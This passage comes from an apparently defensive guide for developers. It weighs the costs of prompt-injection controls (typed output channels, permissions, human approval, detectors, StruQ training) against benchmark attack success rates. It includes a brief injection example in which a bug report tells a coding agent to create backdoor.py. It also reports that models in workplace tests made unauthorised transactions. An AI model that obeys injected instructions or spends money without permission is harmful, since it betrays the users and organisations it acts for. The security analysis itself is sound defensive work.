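N × a × (s0 − s1) × L  >  C

N    requests per year
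a    share of requests that carry an attack
s0   attack success rate without the control
s1   attack success rate with the control
L    loss per successful attack
C    yearly cost of the control, including lost utility
```

Every figure in the following example is invented. The accounts department receives 100,000 emails a year, and 10 of them carry attacks. Of these, 5% succeed, which is one success every two years on average, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $100,000 a year. A typed channel that stopped all of these attacks would cost about $21,000 a year:

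| Cost of the typed channel | Per year |
|---|---|
| Design and construction for $30,000, spread over three years | $10,000 |
| Upkeep and testing | $6,000 |
| 1,000 emails that don't fit the record, at $4 of staff time each | $4,000 |
| Extra model calls at one cent per email | $1,000 |
| Total | $21,000 |

The department should build it. But if each success cost only $50, perhaps because the application could only send out small vouchers, the expected loss would be $25 a year and the channel would be a waste of money.

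Rearranging the rule shows how far off an estimate can be before the decision changes. With the other figures fixed, the channel breaks even at 2.1 attacks a year, a success rate of 1.05%, or a loss of $42,000 per success. The number of attacks is usually the hardest figure to estimate, but the department only needs to know whether it receives at least three a year.

The example assumes that the channel stops every attack. If 1% of attacks still succeeded, it would prevent $80,000 of losses instead of $100,000.

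### Adding honest errors

A schema and the checks behind it can also prevent losses that nobody intended, so the rule needs another term:

```
N × [ a × (s0 − s1) × L  +  (e0 − e1) × M ]  >  C

e0, e1   share of requests with a harmful honest error,
         without and with the control
M        average cost of such an error
```

Suppose 0.2% of the department's emails lead to a wrong payment that costs $60 to sort out. That is 200 errors and $12,000 a year. If range checks and lookups prevent half of them, they save $6,000. In the version with $50 attacks, the total benefit rises from $25 to $6,025, which is still less than the $21,000 cost. However, the schema and the checks without a second model might cost perhaps $3,000, which would be worth paying. The developer should price each part of the design separately.

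The control can also increase the number of errors. A required field with no "cannot tell" option can make a model invent answers where it would otherwise have given none.

Ordinary errors may far outnumber attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, the unauthorised transaction rate was 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 38.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so a developer shouldn't use the percentages in the formula, but they do show that a model that resists nearly all injections can still spend money without permission.

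### Attack success rates in autumn 2026

The 5% success rate in the example is realistic for an older model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time.

The leading models of September 2026 do much better. Gray Swan's newer benchmark has about 1,800 attacks, selected because they worked on several models. They come from public competitions like those that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0%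 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53%, so a developer who uses a cheaper model can't assume it will match the best figure.

At a success rate of 0.1%, the department's expected loss drops from $100,000 to $2,000 a year, and the typed channel no longer pays. But other tests of the same models gave very different rates:

| Model and test | Success rate per attempt | Expected yearly loss in the example |
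|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's fixed attacks | 0.1% | $2,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated attacks | 0.21% | $4,200 |
| Fable 5.1, browser tasks | 2.64% | $52,800 |
| Fable 5.1, adaptive attacker on coding tasks | 9.26% | $185,200 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger adaptive attacker on coding tasks | 56.87% | $1,137,400 |

These tests left out Anthropic's special safeguards against injection. With its strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts on the browser tasks succeeded, but that is too few to rule out a true success rate of about 0.3%.

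The highest figure comes from a test with an unusually well-prepared attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection when they try repeatedly. All the successful attacks were also against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which received about 64% of the requests because a filter for cybersecurity content redirected them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anyone who relies on a model's resistance to attack should therefore find out which model actually answers the requests.

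Coding tasks also differ from reading invoices. The tool-use scenarios in Gray Swan's fixed set are probably closer to the department's work, and Fable 5.1's rate on them was 0.0% even within 15 attempts.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that a better attacker would also fail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

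For an application that will mostly receive mass-mailed attacks, the rate for fixed attacks is a reasonable estimate. A department that makes six-figure payments should expect somebody to prepare an attack specifically for it. If the developer can't tell which rate applies, it is sensible to average the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average is then 1.09% and the expected loss is $21,800, slightly more than the channel costs. Over nine tenths of that loss comes from the less likely case, so a developer who used only the most likely rate would make the wrong decision.

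Low attack success rates are also less reassuring for a company that sells an assistant to many customers. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each copy and the success rate is 0.1%, the attacker can expect one success. The company has to add up the losses across all its customers.

### Cheaper controls

The $100,000 saving assumes that the department has no other defence. The estimate should count only the losses that the typed channel would prevent once the cheaper measures are in place.

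Removing permissions is often the least burdensome control. A model that can draft a payment but not send it doesn't need an elaborate schema to stop it from paying a thief. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which the model, like *SPA*'s planner, fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. This doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own request.

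National cyber agencies also emphasise limiting access. In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies, warned of overly broad access to systems, data and tools. The joint guidance advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent.

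One such solution for the shop is a refund form on its website. The customer logs in, picks the kettle from her own orders and chooses a fault from a menu. The form gives the payment code the same typed record without using a model. OpenAI tells developers that validated drop-down fields can be more secure than open text. The shop would still need a model for customers who prefer to write emails, but the model would handle fewer requests.

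Human approval can be cheap or very expensive, depending on what people have to approve. OpenAI's guide to agent safety recommends that users confirm every operation an agent performs through connected tools, even those that only read data. Paying someone in the accounts department $30 an hour to spend a minute on each of the 100,000 emails would cost about $50,000 a year, and a tired reviewer would still miss some bad payments.

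It makes more sense to check only changes to bank details, by having an employee phone the supplier on a number already on file. If 300 suppliers change their details each year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls cost $1,500 a year. If they prevented 90% of the department's expected loss, only $10,000 would remain, and the typed channel would no longer be worth its $21,000 cost.

Code should decide when a person has to approve something. In the workplace tests of OpenAI's models, an instruction on when to ask the user cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It helped GPT-6 Astra much less, cutting them from 6.8% to 4.3%. Such an instruction works only if the model recognises when it applies and follows it, while a rule in the payment code that holds every payment above $10,000 for approval doesn't depend on the model.

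Injection detectors are cheap to add, since many providers and security companies supply them. Against the stronger coding attacker, Anthropic's detectors reduced the success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, a cut of more than three quarters. On Claude Sonnet 5, they reduced it only from 19.47% to 15.76%. The typed channel would barely be worth its cost if a detector removed 78% of the accounts department's losses, leaving $22,000, but it would clearly be worth it if the detector removed only 19%, leaving $81,000. The developer can't know which case applies without testing the detector on the model in use.

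Another approach is to train the model to ignore injected instructions. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025) put structure into the model's input instead of its output. Their software formats the developer's prompt and the outside data as two separate parts. They then trained a model on examples with instructions in the data part, so that it learned to follow only the prompt. This greatly improved resistance to injection, with little or no loss of utility. Developers who use a hosted model can't retrain it this way, though they benefit from the providers' own training.

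StruQ makes it less likely that an email will take control of the model, and an output schema limits what the model can request if one does, so an application can use both. David Wagner, who co-wrote *StruQ*, also co-wrote the typed-channel paper by Jacob and colleagues, which argues that trained defences and detectors do well on fixed benchmarks but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

OpenAI's guide calls its guardrails "not foolproof" and recommends combining them with other measures, such as schemas between an agent's steps, though some risk remains even then. This is good general advice, but it doesn't cover when to stop adding controls. A developer can decide that with the break-even rule by recalculating the remaining loss after adding each control.

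### Paying for a guarantee

Expected loss is a poor guide when one successful attack could ruin the organisation. Suppose a small firm has $1 million in reserves and would lose $1.5 million in a successful attack. With ten attacks a year and a success rate of 0.1%, its expected loss is $15,000 a year, which is less than the $21,000 a year the channel costs. But over ten years it has nearly a 10% chance of going bankrupt. Paying $6,000 a year more than the expected loss to remove that chance is reasonable for the same reason that people insure their houses.

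The sum also excludes harm to others unless the developer adds it. If a clinic's assistant leaks patient records, the fine may be small, but the patients can't make the information private again. A developer should be willing to pay more than the clinic's own expected loss to prevent such a leak.

Guarantees also don't weaken as attackers improve. Jacob and colleagues observe that many trained defences perform worse as stronger attacks appear. A model that can return only yes or no can't pass on a paragraph of instructions, however skilled the attacker becomes. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and security companies, argues on similar grounds that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component. In this view, rules that the surrounding system enforces complement better model training.

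The NCSC doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes an official who contrasts it with older flaws such as SQL injection, where attackers slip commands into database queries. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection because database software, unlike a language model, can keep data and commands apart. The article also reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications that use language models. The ranking is a reason to ask the five questions, but it doesn't predict how often a particular application will be attacked.

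According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the same official recommends reducing both the risk and the impact of injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". The developer therefore has two sound options when a loss could be ruinous. The first is to use a schema whose worst allowed output can't cause that loss, with code that enforces the schema. The second, if no such schema exists, is to keep the model out of the decision.

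Schema-constrained output is worth paying for only if it prevents the loss the firm is worried about. If the schema still lets the model enter any bank account, it doesn't protect the firm from a payment to the wrong account that would bankrupt it.

### Three applications

The decision differs between the shop's refund service, a coding agent that repairs software from public bug reports, and a brainstorming assistant with no retrieval or tools.

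| Question | Refunds by email | Coding agent | Brainstorming assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output trigger an action? | Yes, payments | Yes, code changes and commands | No |
| Does the model read untrusted content? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the developer list the outputs? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the worst allowed output? | A capped refund to the original card | Harmful code | Bad or offensive ideas |
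| Would a cheaper control do as much? | Only partly | Mostly: isolation and code review | Yes: plain-text display and a content filter |
| Decision | Use the schema | Constrain only the risky actions | Use no schema |

For the refund service, most of the protection comes from the checks in the payment code. Suppose 100 attacks arrive in a year and 5% succeed. With a cap of €100 per refund, the loss is at most €500 a year, which is too little to justify an elaborate design. But the payment code needs a typed record anyway, so the safer fields add almost no cost. The shop should therefore keep its design with one quarantined model and ordinary code, and it has no security reason to pay for a second model.

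The coding agent faces a more serious threat. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a bug report describes an insecure hash function (hash functions are a standard tool for protecting passwords) and then includes an instruction to create a file called backdoor.py. But a strict typed channel also prevents useful fixes, and in the researchers' test it lowered utility by 35.1 percentage points. If a company received 1,000 bug reports a year and each successful repair were worth $200, a loss of that size would mean 351 fewer repairs, or $70,200 a year.

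With five attacks a year and a success rate of 57%, as in Anthropic's hardest coding test, the channel would break even only if each success cost about $25,000. An agent with access to passwords and the live software could easily cause that much damage. An agent confined to a disposable copy with no secrets or network connection probably couldn't, as long as a programmer reviewed every change before release. The company should therefore start with isolation and review. It can then apply strict schemas to the few actions that reach beyond the copy, such as submitting a change. If reviewers keep finding planted code, it can also consider short hints between two models.

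The brainstorming assistant has no attacks to prevent, so a schema would add no security, and any drawback is enough reason to leave it out. One possible drawback is less varied ideas. A content filter can deal with offensive suggestions, and people can ignore bad ones. The developer would have to ask the questions again if the assistant gained web search, a shared memory or the ability to read uploaded files, because each of these could bring in text from a stranger. Even then, only new actions the assistant could take would need a schema, and its ideas could stay as free text.
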